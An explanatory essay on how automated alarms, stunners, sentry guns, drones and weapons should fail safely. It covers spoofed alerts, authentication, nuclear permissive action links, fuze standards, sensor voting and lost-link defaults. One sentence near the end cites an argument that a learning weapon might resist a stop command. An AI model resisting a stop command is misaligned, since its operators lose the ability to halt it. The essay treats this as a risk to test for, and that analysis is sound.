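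In 2019 somebody set off the sirens in two Dallas suburbs, DeSoto and Lancaster. Officials first suspected a mechanical malfunction, and one city told residents to rely on phone alerts, its website and social media, CBS News reported. The sirens were out of service as severe storms arrived, according to Smart Cities Dive. An attacker can therefore disable a town's sirens by setting off a false alarm and waiting for the owners to switch the system off.

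### False alerts on phones

Mobile phones also accept emergency broadcasts without checking who sent them. *Phishing can masquerade as emergency alerts for disasters, researchers warn* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which phones displayed fake alerts as genuine ones. The weakness follows from the sensible aim of reaching every phone in an area, including phones with no valid subscription, since any check on the sender has to work for all of them.

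On 1 November 2026 users of Ukraine's Air Raid Alert app, particularly in Kyiv, received false warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting. The developers turned off notifications and suspended the app, while the national alert system and the street sirens worked as usual, according to UA.News' *The Air Raid Alert app has partially resumed operations following a cyberattack*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine and Russia report cyberattacks on emergency apps* (2026) reported that, according to authorities, the app was working again overnight. The developers could switch the app off without losing all warnings because the others did not depend on it.

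George Loukas, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News' *Hackers have hijacked grocery store freezers and accessed France's blood banks* that a hacker can do "anything the device is already allowed to do". This is a strong argument for building limits into the hardware. If a physical timer cuts off an automatic stunner after a few seconds, no command from a hacker or the owner can lengthen the shock.

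### The hotel whose guests were not trapped

In January 2017 the Romantik Seehotel Jägerwirt, a hotel in the Austrian Alps, disclosed that ransomware had hit its computers. Ransomware scrambles data until the victim pays. The attack stopped the hotel from making key cards and disrupted its reservations and tills. The hotel, which had 180 guests, paid about €1,500 in bitcoin. Early news reports claimed that the hackers had locked guests inside their rooms.

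Christoph Brandstätter, the hotel's managing director, denied that guests had been locked in their rooms. He said that international fire codes require electronic hotel locks to open from the inside even when the system fails (Morris, 2017). His reason is loosely worded, because no single fire code covers every country, but his conclusion is very probably right. Ordinary hotel doors have mechanical inside handles, so ransomware on a reception computer can't hold them shut.

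The hotel had an interest in denying the story, but there is other evidence against it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the claim "ridiculous" in *IoT Ransomware against Austrian Hotel* (2017). One of the first outlets to report the story withdrew it, according to SecureHotel's *hotel hacked, guests NOT trapped in their rooms, but security upgraded, nonetheless* (2017). According to Infopackets' *Hotel Ditches Key Cards After Ransomware Attack*, the story began as a press release in which the hotel warned others about security, then passed through a news agency and an Austrian news site to the English-language press.

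Reports conflict on whether the attack kept guests out of their rooms. Digital Trends' *No mini-bar for you* reported that guests who left their rooms could not get back in. According to IFSEC Global, Brandstätter told a reporter that "nobody was locked in or out" and that the only problem was that the hotel could not make new key cards for a day. These accounts could both be partly true if existing cards still worked but guests who needed a new one could not get it. Interviews with guests would help settle this.

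The hotel went back to metal keys. A thief can copy a metal key, but nobody can disable every lock in the building at once from another country.

### Deceived sensors and insiders

An attacker can change what the sensors detect without interfering with the system's commands. They can make a threat look harmless so that the system ignores it, or make something harmless look like a threat so that the system acts. For example, a false fire alarm can unlock an office door, and a decoy transmitter can attract a radar-homing munition.

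Satellite navigation is vulnerable because receivers work out their position and the time from weak radio signals, which stronger false ones can override. Residents of the Kyiv region once found that their phones placed them in Belarus and had switched their alarm clocks to Belarusian time, so some people arrived at work an hour early. Rambler's Russian-language report, *Phone geolocation failure during air-raid alert reported in Ukraine*, relays the explanation that military jamming equipment was probably sending false signals. The evidence is second-hand, but false signals could affect any machine that relies on satellite navigation. A drone could leave its permitted area, and a door that unlocks at set hours could open early.

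Checking who sent a command doesn't help here, because body heat and radar echoes carry no proof of who produced them. The nearest equivalent for aircraft is identification friend or foe equipment, which failed to protect the Tornado in 2003. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, since an airliner or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment won't reply.

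Using two types of sensor forces an attacker to deceive both. This helps less against attacks than against accidents, because an attacker who has learned to deceive both can do it every time.

Software can also check whether a reading is plausible. A sentry gun bolted to a concrete base can't move, so a sudden change in its reported position is a sign of interference, and the gun should hold fire and alert someone.

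An attacker may set off an alarm night after night until the guards stop responding or the owner makes the sensor less sensitive. Each one looks like an ordinary false alarm, so the owner may blame the equipment.

Insiders have valid keys or passwords, so they don't need to deceive the system. They include guards, installers who know a maintenance password, former employees whose access nobody cancelled, and honest staff whom someone has threatened. After the cell doors opened at the Miami jail in 2013, the corrections director wanted to know whether officers were involved. Encryption would not have settled this, because an officer at the control desk sends genuine commands.

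### When the attacker chooses the failure

Suppose an office door unlocks when the power fails, and the power is out for one hour a year. A burglar who arrives at a random hour has a 1 in 8,760 chance of finding the door open, but one who cuts the power finds it open every time. Accurate figures for how often the power fails therefore don't help the owner predict burglaries.

If a weapon becomes inert when it loses its radio link, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. Attackers can also disable a system by striking something it depends on. Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator* reported that air-raid alerts stopped working in Bucha, Irpin and several other places near Kyiv when a cyberattack hit Kyivstar, a large Ukrainian phone operator.

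Owners who think mainly about attackers have a reason to choose a harmful default state, because cutting the power won't help a burglar if the door stays locked, and jamming won't help an enemy if the gun keeps firing at whatever it detects.

An attacker can exploit a harmful default as well as a safe one. If a gun fires freely after losing its radio link, anyone with a jammer can make it dangerous to farmers or the owner's patrols, and the owner will probably get the blame. If an exit locks when the power fails, an arsonist can cut the power and trap everyone inside. Ordinary power cuts and broken radios, which are much more common than attacks, would also injure people.

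For most systems it is better to keep the harmless default and reduce what an attacker gains by causing it. The owner can make the failure harder to cause by running the power cable inside the protected area or adding a second link on a different route. Batteries also help, but a battery that holds an exit shut needs a time limit, or it could trap people inside, which fire codes try to prevent.

The owner can also make tampering noticeable by having the system send a short message to the control room every few seconds. A missing message sets off an alarm. Either a storm or a burglar could have stopped the messages, so somebody has to go and look.

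A passive barrier, such as a wall or a storeroom door with a mechanical latch and inside handle, stays in place when the electronics fail. Barriers only delay a determined person, so they need to hold for longer after the alarm sounds than the guards take to arrive. If breaking through takes ten minutes and the guards take six to arrive, the barrier works if the alarm sounds at the first blow, but not if it sounds only after the intruder is through.

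People can also give the warnings themselves. UNN reported that during the Kyivstar failure, a second warning system repeated the alerts, and police and rescue crews were to announce air raids by loudspeaker where there were problems. Loudspeaker announcements are slower than automatic alerts, but a phone outage can't stop them.

These replies are much weaker for a ship's defence against missiles. A thin hull won't stop a missile and no guard can arrive in time, so the crew loses its protection if an enemy can stop the gun from firing. The case for accepting some risk of a wrongful shot is strongest for the ship and much weaker for a warehouse, where a wall and a call to the police are usually enough.

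### Controlling who can give the order

Four kinds of control limit who can make a system act.

| Control | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Outsiders who imitate the owner | Jamming, stolen keys or a hacked control computer |
| Separate permission to arm and to fire | Someone with only one of the two permissions | Deceived sensors, once the weapon is armed |
| Two-person rule | One rogue, blackmailed or careless insider | Two people who agree, or one who approves without checking |
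| Permissive action link | Thieves, allies or crews without the codes | A wrongful order that comes with the right codes |

Encryption hides what a message contains, while authentication shows who sent it. In a common arrangement, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from each command. The receiver repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the two codes differ. Each command also needs a number or a time, so that an attacker can't record a genuine command and replay it later.

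Requiring authentication for a stop command can block rescuers as well as attackers. If switching off an electric fence requires a key, a passer-by can't help someone stuck against the wires, but without that requirement a burglar can switch it off too. For a shop or a builder's yard, an unprotected stop switch is probably better, because the worst result is a theft. A gun that guards an air base needs a protected switch, because attackers would otherwise use it to disable the gun first.

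Requiring separate permission to arm a weapon and to fire it gives people two chances to prevent a mistake or a crime. The Super aEgis II sentry gun works this way when an operator controls it, but in automatic mode its sensors trigger firing. Arming is then the last decision a person makes, so arming the gun and switching it to automatic both need the strictest control.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. It is too slow for stopping a missile, but an owner can apply it beforehand, when staff arm a system or change its settings. It works only if the second person is willing to refuse. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado was also meant to act as a check, but trusted the software.

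Permissive action links (PALs) on US nuclear weapons combine several of these controls. In a 2004 talk, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin called the PAL "the cryptographic combination lock on nuclear weapons". According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, people must enter two different codes at about the same time to arm a weapon, so one person can't do it alone.

The locks (PALs) were originally a precaution against allies. By the early 1960s the United States had sent nuclear weapons to NATO countries in Europe, and President Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit the locks. In June 1962 he ordered them installed. Documents at the National Security Archive show that officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Bellovin also lists terrorists and American troops acting on their own or under pressure among the people the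 locks guard against.

Permissive action links (PALs) keep a nuclear weapon harmless by default and are very hard to bypass. Some newer versions reportedly wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it, without causing a nuclear explosion. The owner loses the bomb, which is far better than letting a thief use it, although the conventional explosives inside could still kill people nearby.

An enemy can exploit this default too, by cutting communications so that the codes never reach the crew. Military leaders objected to the locks partly because they feared the weapons would be less ready for use. Commanders want nuclear weapons to work whenever ordered and at no other time, but a lock that helps prevent unauthorized use can also make the weapons less likely to work when ordered.

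Codes also protect a weapon only from people who don't know them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, replied that Blair had confused permissive action links (PALs) with other systems for controlling the use of weapons. If Blair was right about the zeros, the distinction would have made little practical difference, because a code can't stop crews who know it from launching.

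## How do engineers choose the state a system falls into?

Engineers choose a default state by weighing the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of failing to act when needed. For most systems that use force on people, this favours doing nothing, because a system without working sensors has no evidence that anyone is a threat. Acting can be the better default where real attacks are common and missing one is disastrous, as on a warship in battle.

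### How sure should a system be before it acts?

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the person detected is a real threat, C(wrong) the cost of acting against a harmless person, and C(miss) the cost of letting a real threat through. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong), and holding back has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is the better choice only if

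p > C(wrong) / (C(wrong) + C(miss))

If the owner of an automatic stunner thinks a wrongful stun is 20 times as bad as a missed intruder, the stunner should fire only when the probability of a real intruder is above 20/21, or about 95%. At the fence where activations were correct 9% of the time with one sensor and 90% with two independent sensors, it should not fire in either case. Sending a guard to look does almost no harm to an innocent person, so the threshold can be much lower. If a wasted trip is a fiftieth as bad as a missed intruder, the threshold is about 2%, and one sensor is enough.

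This version of the rule assumes that the only alternative to stunning is doing nothing. If a guard would stop four intruders out of five, the stunner's only advantage over the guard is stopping the fifth, so the threshold rises to 99%. An owner with good guards has little reason to let a stunner fire by itself.

The rule also needs a real probability, and an image classifier's confidence score isn't one. To check that a score of 95% means a 95% chance that the person is an intruder, the owner would need records of many people who got that score at that site, including how many were intruders. At a yard with one intruder a year, collecting those records would take decades.

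The same rule gives the default state. When the sensors fail, the only evidence left is how rare intruders are. At the builder's yard, one detection in 73,000 was an intruder, so firing at whoever was there would make sense only if missing an intruder were about 73,000 times as bad as stunning a harmless person. Hardly any owner could justify that weighting, so a stunner whose sensors have failed should hold fire.

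Suppose that a power cut at a warehouse coincides with an attempted theft one time in 100, and with a fire that would kill someone locked inside one time in 10,000. A door that unlocks when the power fails would allow one theft per 100 power cuts, while a door that locks people in would cause one death per 10,000. Locking people in is better only if a death counts for less than 100 thefts. Even if thieves cut the power and made theft far more common, a lock with a mechanical handle on the inside would be better than one that traps people.

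### Who sets the costs?

The owner usually sets the costs and has a reason to set C(wrong) too low, because a theft harms the owner, while a mistaken stun harms someone else. If the owner counts only the compensation a victim might win, and considers that about as bad as a theft, the threshold for stunning someone falls from 95% to 50%. Up to half of the people the system stuns could then be harmless.

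The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, sorts accidents into four categories of severity. One death, one permanent total disability and a loss of $10 million all count as "catastrophic", and so would 100 deaths. An injury that causes no lost workdays is "negligible". Many accidental stuns would fall into that category, but lost workdays are a better measure of harm to soldiers than to children or pensioners, who don't work.

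Officials then combine severity with probability. An accident that could kill but has less than a one in a million chance of happening normally rates as a medium risk, and so does a negligible injury that happens all the time. An organisation with thousands of hazards to rank needs some such scale, but the scale hides the judgement that these two risks deserve equal concern.

In the standard, an "acceptable risk" is one that the responsible official is willing to accept. For high and serious risks, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree. Designers must consider harm to the public when they look for hazards, but people who live near a sentry gun have no representative when officials decide whether to accept the risk.

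The standard also counts only unintended harm as an accident. Another Pentagon document, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), calls a state safe if it poses an acceptable risk, and gives the example of an armed weapon engaging a target, which is safe "except to the enemy". This is reasonable for a weapon, but safety then depends on who counts as the enemy. If the owner of a sentry gun sets it to fire at anyone in a zone after dark and it shoots a farmer who walks in, the shooting counts as an accident only if somebody had decided that the gun should not shoot him.

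Other military safety rules also focus on the weapon's own side. *MIL-STD-1316*, the American standard for warhead fuzes, limits how often a fuze's safety system may fail. According to *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier revision, those limits apply until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), then an analyst for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, proposed three mandatory performance measures for autonomous weapons. They cover protecting friendly personnel, helping the system survive and fitting it into military networks. Hall also wants safeguards against hitting people by mistake, but none of his three measures would count people hit that way.

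The Pentagon has since paid more attention to civilians. According to a briefing by DeLuca, an amendment to MIL-STD-882E added measures to reduce civilian harm. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates the amendment to 27 September 2023. In the 2012 foreword, the Pentagon promised to protect "personnel" from accidental death. Its current description, in USD(R&E)'s *System Safety Engineering*, adds "mitigating risk to civilians from harm".

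### Circuits that need power to act

Engineers face the same choice when they design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants. In a power-to-hold circuit, current holds a valve open, and a spring closes it when the current stops. A broken wire therefore causes a needless shutdown, which is expensive but obvious. In a power-to-act circuit, the valve closes only when it receives current. A broken wire doesn't shut the plant down, but it keeps the valve from closing in an emergency, and nobody may notice the fault until then.

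Engineers tend to use power-to-hold circuits, which act when power is lost, if the action is harmless, and power-to-act circuits if the action itself can hurt people. Fire-extinguishing systems that flood a room with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside, normally need power to release the gas. To find broken wires, designers continuously pass a small current through the release circuit. The current is too weak to open the valve, and an alarm sounds if it stops.

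An automatic gun or stunner should need power to fire, so that a dead supply leaves it harmless. Its permission to fire should also depend on a continuous current, so that any interruption withdraws it. For example, if current flows through a stop button and pressing it breaks the circuit, a cut cable also stops the gun. If the button has to send a stop signal instead, a cut cable disables the button and the gun keeps firing.

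Requiring a permission signal makes a gun more likely to fail when it is needed. Any loose connector in the permission circuit disarms it, and an attacker who finds the cable can disarm it too. Owners sometimes bypass a circuit that keeps disarming their equipment, which leaves them with no protection. Weekly false trips are therefore dangerous even if each one is harmless.

### How many sensors should agree?

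Engineers can reduce both kinds of failure by using several channels, each a sensor with its own wiring and electronics, and combining their outputs by voting. A 1-of-2 system acts when either of its two channels triggers, a 2-of-2 system acts only when both trigger, and a 2-of-3 system acts when any two of its three channels trigger.

Standard approximations predict how well each arrangement works, as long as faults are rare. For one channel, let λ be the number of dangerous faults per year that nobody notices until the next test, and S the number of spurious signals per year. Let T be the time between tests and R the time a repair takes, both in years.

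| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Erroneous activations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | λT / 2 | S |
| 1-of-2 | (λT)² / 3 | 2S |
| 2-of-2 | λT | 2S²R |
| 2-of-3 | (λT)² | 6S²R |

A single channel's chance of failure on demand rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, so the average is λT/2. A 1-of-2 system fails only if both channels are broken, and the average chance of that is (λT)²/3. A 2-of-2 system fails if either channel is broken, so its average is twice that of a single channel. A 2-of-3 system fails if any two channels are broken, and there are three such pairs, so its average is three times that of a 1-of-2 system.

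A 1-of-2 system acts on a spurious signal from either channel, so it activates erroneously twice as often as a single channel. A 2-of-2 system activates erroneously only if the second channel gives a spurious signal before the first is repaired, which happens 2S × SR times a year. In a 2-of-3 system, any of the three channels can give the first spurious signal and either of the other two can give the second, so the rate is 3S × 2SR.

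The table assumes that each channel has 0.02 dangerous unnoticed faults and gives 0.1 spurious signals a year, that the owner tests the channels yearly, and that a repair takes a week. It shows the results if the channels fail independently, and if one fault in ten, of either kind, affects all the channels at once.

| Arrangement | Misses per 10,000 real threats | Time between erroneous activations | Misses, with shared faults | Time between activations, with shared faults |
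|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 100 | 10 years | 100 | 10 years |
| 1-of-2 | 1.3 | 5 years | 11 | 5 years |
| 2-of-2 | 200 | 2,600 years | 190 | 97 years |
| 2-of-3 | 4 | 870 years | 13 | 91 years |

If faults are independent, 2-of-3 voting misses far fewer threats than a single channel and almost never acts by mistake, which is why plants use it where both kinds of failure are serious. Shared faults remove most of this improvement. They cut the time between erroneous activations from 870 years to 91, and a fourth or fifth channel would hardly help because the shared faults would remain.

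Shared faults can come from heat, damp, a common power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake on every channel. In *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (2012), Janow, who chaired the US Army's fuze safety board, distinguishes a common cause, such as heat that damages two parts in different ways, from a common mode, such as two switches that both stick open for unrelated reasons. Designers guard against common causes by separating the channels and using different types of sensor. Buying the sensors from different manufacturers helps less if both contain the same chip.

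Frequent testing can prevent more missed threats than extra equipment. A single channel tested monthly misses about 8 threats in 10,000, fewer than a 1-of-2 system with yearly tests and shared faults. But a test that exercises a weapon's firing circuit could set the weapon off. US Army fuze reviewers prefer built-in tests that check only whether the fuze's circuits are intact.

These figures cover broken equipment but not working sensors that mistake a deer for a burglar, which can happen every night. The 2,600 years in the table is therefore no reason to trust a stunner with two heat sensors. Voting should work the other way for a stop command. If a gun has two emergency stop buttons, pressing either one should stop it, because a needless stop is usually much less harmful than a gun that keeps firing.

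### Two conditions before a weapon can arm

The MIL-STD-882E standard ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, for example by building a wall instead of installing a stunner. If not, they should change the design to make accidents rarer or less severe, then add engineered safety devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone where an accident could kill or permanently disable someone. By this ranking, the plastic guard that Stun Tech added to its stun belt transmitters was a better remedy than the extra training.

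One of the oldest safety methods is to require two independent conditions before a weapon can arm. In *Proving Fuze Safety*, an engineer's briefing from the US Army's fuze division, Redington (2024) writes that most First World War fuzes had a single safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off unintentionally. Second World War fuzes introduced the two-condition requirement. According to Redington, most fuze safety rules exist because soldiers and civilians were killed.

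The modern fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two safety features, each of which can keep the weapon from arming. A different physical condition must release each one, such as the shock of firing or the spin of a shell in flight. Speed and acceleration don't count as different conditions, because a weapon that accelerates also gains speed. SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed that the 2017 revision was still valid.

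Janow distinguishes these conditions, which engineers call environments, from events. A wiring fault could imitate an event such as pressing a launch button, but it can't accelerate a missile. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a training exercise for designers, describes a missile whose guidance computer reports to the fuze that it has sensed an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds after the launch signal. The quiz rejects this as an arming condition because the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself, so a faulty computer could arm it on the ground.

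The standard also gives preference to fuzes that get their arming energy from the launch or flight instead of a precharged battery. A shell in a warehouse then lacks both the conditions and the energy to arm. After a fuze fails or reaches the end of its working life, it must drain its firing energy. *MIL-STD-1316E* allowed 30 minutes for this. The revision Janow describes replaced the fixed limit with the shortest time the weapon's mission allows.

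According to Redington, the standard allows no more than one fuze in a million to arm by accident before launch, one in 10,000 before leaving the launch tube, and one in 1,000 before reaching a safe distance from the crew. No more than one in a million may explode before the weapon leaves the tube, and after that the explosion rate must be as low as practical.

Designers reach such low figures by making an accident depend on two independent faults, as with the two sensors at the fence. Two independent locks that each fail one time in 1,000 will both fail one time in a million. If either fault alone could cause an accident, the rate would be about one in 500. If 1% of the faults in one lock also break the other, both fail about one time in 90,000, 11 times the permitted rate.

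Redington warns that the answer is only as good as the assumptions, and that calculations relying on probabilities below one in a trillion miss the point. In one of his examples, certified components failed because somebody had marked them with the word "pass", a cause nobody would have put on a list of possible faults.

A stunner on a warehouse wall is never launched, so its designer needs other conditions. A guard's key switch and a sensor that shows the outer gate is shut would be reasonably independent, but a card reader and a computer that gets its information from that reader would not.

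For unmanned military systems, the Department of Defense guide recommends two separate, verified messages, one to arm and one to fire, for both lethal and less-lethal weapons. A person or program must take a distinct action to produce each message, the weapon must receive them in the right order, and they must not both originate inside the machine that fires. The guide lets software approve a shot under criteria that an operator has set or checked, so a person need not approve each one. Programmes can depart from these recommendations if they record their reasons and the responsible official accepts the risk.

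The guide also recommends loading and powering weapons as late as possible. It gives the example of a defensive weapon that detects a false radar image while its firing power is connected. The loss of the Hornet in 2003 began in much the same way.

### Strong and weak links

A nuclear weapon has to stay safe in accidents that its designers can't fully predict, such as an aircraft crash followed by a fuel fire. Heat could destroy a safety switch and leave a path for current to reach the detonators. American designers therefore control the order in which parts fail.

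A strong link is a switch that blocks a weapon's firing current until it receives a specific pattern of signals that stray electricity is extremely unlikely to produce. Designers build it to keep blocking through severe heat and shock. A weak link is a part that the weapon can't fire without, such as a capacitor. Designers choose one that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, and they put the two close together so that the same fire heats both. The weak link should then fail before the fire damages the strong link, leaving the weapon unable to fire.

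A crash could crush the weak link's surroundings without heating them, which is why the strong link must withstand shock on its own.

The idea is useful in much simpler equipment, such as an automatic stunner. Too much current can weld the contacts of its relay together and leave it permanently switched on. A fuse that melts at a lower current than it takes to weld the contacts makes the stunner fail switched off instead.

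### Keeping software behind a simpler lock

Designers can measure how often a switch fails by testing thousands of switches, but testing thousands of copies of a program only repeats the same test. MIL-STD-882E therefore bases the amount of checking on how much harm the software could do and how much control it has, rather than on a failure rate.

The standard calls software autonomous if it controls hazardous equipment and leaves no time for anyone or anything to detect a fault and prevent an accident. It is semi-autonomous if independent safety mechanisms have time to step in. The software in a sentry gun that fires within a second of detecting someone would be autonomous. Adding a ten-second warning and a separate cut-off could make it semi-autonomous. If the gun could kill, this change would not reduce the required checking, and the designers would still have to analyse the code. If the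 worst outcome were a permanent partial disability, the change would let them skip the code analysis.

The Department of Defense standard also allows a programme manager who doesn't want to pay for all the checks to record the missing work as a high risk and ask a senior official to accept it. This identifies who made the decision, but it doesn't make the software any safer.

Redington's method is more demanding. The analyst assumes that the software will certainly fail and asks whether the remaining hardware is enough. If software controls the trigger and a mechanical lock fails one time in a million, the analyst rates the pair at one failure in a million, because the software is assumed to fail every time. Designers can then change the program without recalculating its failure rate, as long as the new version can't open the lock.

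For unmanned systems, the Pentagon guide proposes a "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or a simple, predictable program reviews the actions a more complex program is about to take and can block them. A checkpoint for a sentry gun might allow shots only inside a fixed arc, only between set hours and at most twice before a person resets it. Engineers can test those three rules thoroughly, which they can't do for an image classifier, but the rules would still allow the gun to shoot a neighbour if all three were met.

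A machine learning system that keeps learning in service is no longer the system that engineers tested. The guide recommends that new behaviour have no effect on safety functions until engineers have validated it, and that operators be able to switch learning off.

### Measures that stop or limit the action

A dead-man control lets a machine run only while somebody holds it down, like the lever on a lawnmower that stops the blade when released. It stops the machine if the operator faints, falls or runs away, but not if the operator tapes the lever down or clenches a fist in panic. Some industrial robots have a three-position switch, which stops the robot if the operator lets go or squeezes too hard.

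Engineers can put a dead-man control on the arming of a system without an operator, though not on its trigger. An automatic gun, for example, might disarm itself after each hour unless a guard renews its permission to stay armed. The gun would therefore disarm if the guards were overpowered, were evacuated or forgot. A shorter interval reduces the time an abandoned gun stays dangerous, but it gives the guards more work and more chances to forget.

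A watchdog timer does the same job for a computer. The main program must reset the timer regularly, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the program freezes and 200 milliseconds pass without a reset, the timer cuts power to the firing circuit. A watchdog can't detect the error when a program runs normally but mistakes a child for a burglar. Many watchdogs also restart the computer, so a gun must be disarmed when its computer restarts. The Department of Defense guide recommends that a system enter a known, confirmed safe state whenever it starts or restarts.

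A warning followed by a delay gives people time to leave and a supervisor time to intervene. The delay needs to match the size of the zone. Someone who walks at a metre a second needs 20 seconds to leave a zone 20 metres deep, so the paintball camera's five-second countdown would be long enough only for people within five metres of the edge. A delay also helps an attacker, who can use it to take cover or do damage.

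Using reversible measures first, such as a light, then a voice, then a painful sound, reduces harm and gives better evidence of who is an intruder. At the fence where only 9% of detections are correct, suppose that a spoken warning makes 90% of harmless people leave but only 20% of intruders. Intruders would then make up about 43% of the people who stayed, still well below the 95% required for the stunner. The harmless people who stay are also likely to include those who are deaf, injured or too young to understand, so the system would concentrate its force on the people least able to avoid it.

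Limits on duration and repetition keep a stunner from shocking a collapsed person again and again, but their reliability depends on how the designer stores them. If a stunner counts its shocks in memory that it loses when it restarts, a fault that keeps restarting the computer also keeps resetting the count. Loading only two cartridges is a cruder limit, but a restart can't reset it.

A maintenance lockout protects the technician, who has to work inside the danger zone when the system is most likely to behave unexpectedly. The technician switches off the power at a physical disconnect, padlocks it and keeps the key. If three people are working, each adds a padlock, so nobody can restore the power until all three have left. A "maintenance mode" in the software is a poor substitute, because the software itself may be under repair. The technician also has to drain any stored energy, such as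 the charge in a capacitor. Afterwards, somebody has to check that the system is back in service, because a system left disabled won't respond to an intruder.

All these measures assume that a stop command works. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues, without experiments, that a learning weapon might resist such a command, so the weapon's makers have to test how it responds.

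### When no state is safe

Some systems have no harmless state to fall into. Unlocking a psychiatric ward's doors in a power cut endangers some patients, but keeping them locked endangers others if there is a fire. A shell in flight can't return to the gun, and an aircraft that shuts down in the air falls.

Engineers then try to leave the dangerous situation before a second fault makes it worse. Redington describes a 1997 space shuttle mission that was cut short. In his account, a technician had not followed an instruction to cut some strings with scissors. A fuel cell failed, and the crew shut down equipment to save power. Moisture condensed in the cabin, and one of the three units that measured the shuttle's motion stopped working. The shuttle could still fly with the other two, but the flight rules required three, so the crew came home. The shuttle had no safe "off" state in orbit, but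 it could land while it still had a spare unit.

A system can also give up only some of its functions. An air-defence battery that can no longer identify friendly aircraft could stop firing automatically, keep tracking targets and ask a person to approve each shot. This protects friendly pilots but gives the people under attack less protection, though they may have more time to take shelter if the radar still warns them. The Department of Defense guide allows a system to have several safe states, depending on whether it is in training, under water or in the air. It also allows a machine to change mode without first confirming that it is safe, as long as the new mode is safer than the old one.

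The decision rule still helps when every available state can kill people. Suppose a missile would kill 100 people on a warship, and the only friendly aircraft nearby each carry a crew of two. If the captain counts all lives equally, the gun should fire when the probability of a real missile is above 2%. Near an airline route, where a mistake could kill 300 passengers, the threshold is 75%. The right default state therefore depends on where the ship is, so the crew has to set it for those waters before anything fails.

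## What should an armed machine do when it loses contact with people?

An armed machine that loses contact with its supervisors should not gain any authority. If a person has already approved an attack and the machine can finish it within seconds, letting it finish may be reasonable. Otherwise it should stop looking for targets and make itself harmless. Armies often want the machine to do more than this, because otherwise an enemy could disable their weapons by jamming communications.

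The machine first has to detect that it has lost contact. Like a watchdog timer, it can treat the link as lost when its controller's regular messages stop arriving for a set time, which the designer has to choose. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so a long wait lets it travel far on old orders. A very short wait makes it drop into its default state whenever a hill briefly blocks the signal.

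Links can also fail in only one direction. If the video stops but commands still get through, the operator can't see the target but can call off the attack. If commands stop but the video still works, the operator can only watch. The operator can't properly approve a new target in either case, so a safe design treats both as a lost link.

### Six possible defaults

| Default on link loss | Risk to civilians | Risk to the machine's own side | Effect on the mission |
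|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm and come down | The wreck may hit someone and leaves explosive on the ground | The enemy captures the machine | No attack |
| Return | Low, unless it crashes on the way | It may lead the enemy to its crew, or land with a live warhead | No attack, but the machine can fly again |
| Wait for the link | Low until the fuel runs out | The enemy has time to shoot it down | A delay |
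| Self-destruct | Blast and debris wherever it happens to be | Low if it is far away | No attack, and the machine is gone |
| Finish an attack on a target a person chose | Civilians may have arrived since the choice | Friendly troops may have arrived too | The attack goes ahead |
| Choose a new target | Software may pick the wrong person, and nobody can stop it | It may pick friendly troops | An attack goes ahead, perhaps on something the commander wanted to spare |

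A fixed machine has the easiest choice. A sentry gun can hold fire, sound an alarm and stay where it is, although this leaves a gap in the guard. The choice is harder for a drone because it has to come down eventually. Disarming the warhead prevents an explosion, but the drone can still crash, and whoever finds the wreck can't tell whether the warhead is safe.

A drone that loses contact can fly home only if it knows where it is, and an enemy who jams its radio link may jam satellite navigation as well. If it waits for contact to return, it still needs a rule for what to do if that doesn't happen. Designers can combine several defaults. For example, a drone might climb to look for a signal, circle for two minutes and then fly home, or disarm and land in open ground if it can't find its way.

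A drone that loses contact might finish an attack its operator chose or pick a new target itself. From the ground, these look the same, but only in the first case has a person looked at the target and decided to attack it. That decision becomes less reliable with time, because a lorry that stood alone when the operator chose it may have a bus beside it ten minutes later.

### Mines and the rule of one hour

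Armies and navies faced this problem long before drones, because a mine loses contact with its owner as soon as the owner leaves. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, naval mines drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral ships. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

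The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines sets a default state for loss of contact by requiring an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. A mine can do this with a clock or a valve that lets in water, without having to tell a warship from a ferry. The convention is weaker on anchored mines, which have no deadline as long as their cables hold.

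Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay active. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be lying there after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. A farmer who finds one can't tell whether it still works, and it contains explosive either way. Deminers therefore have to treat every one as live. The rule saves lives among people who step on mines without seeing them, but the farmer still can't safely use his field.

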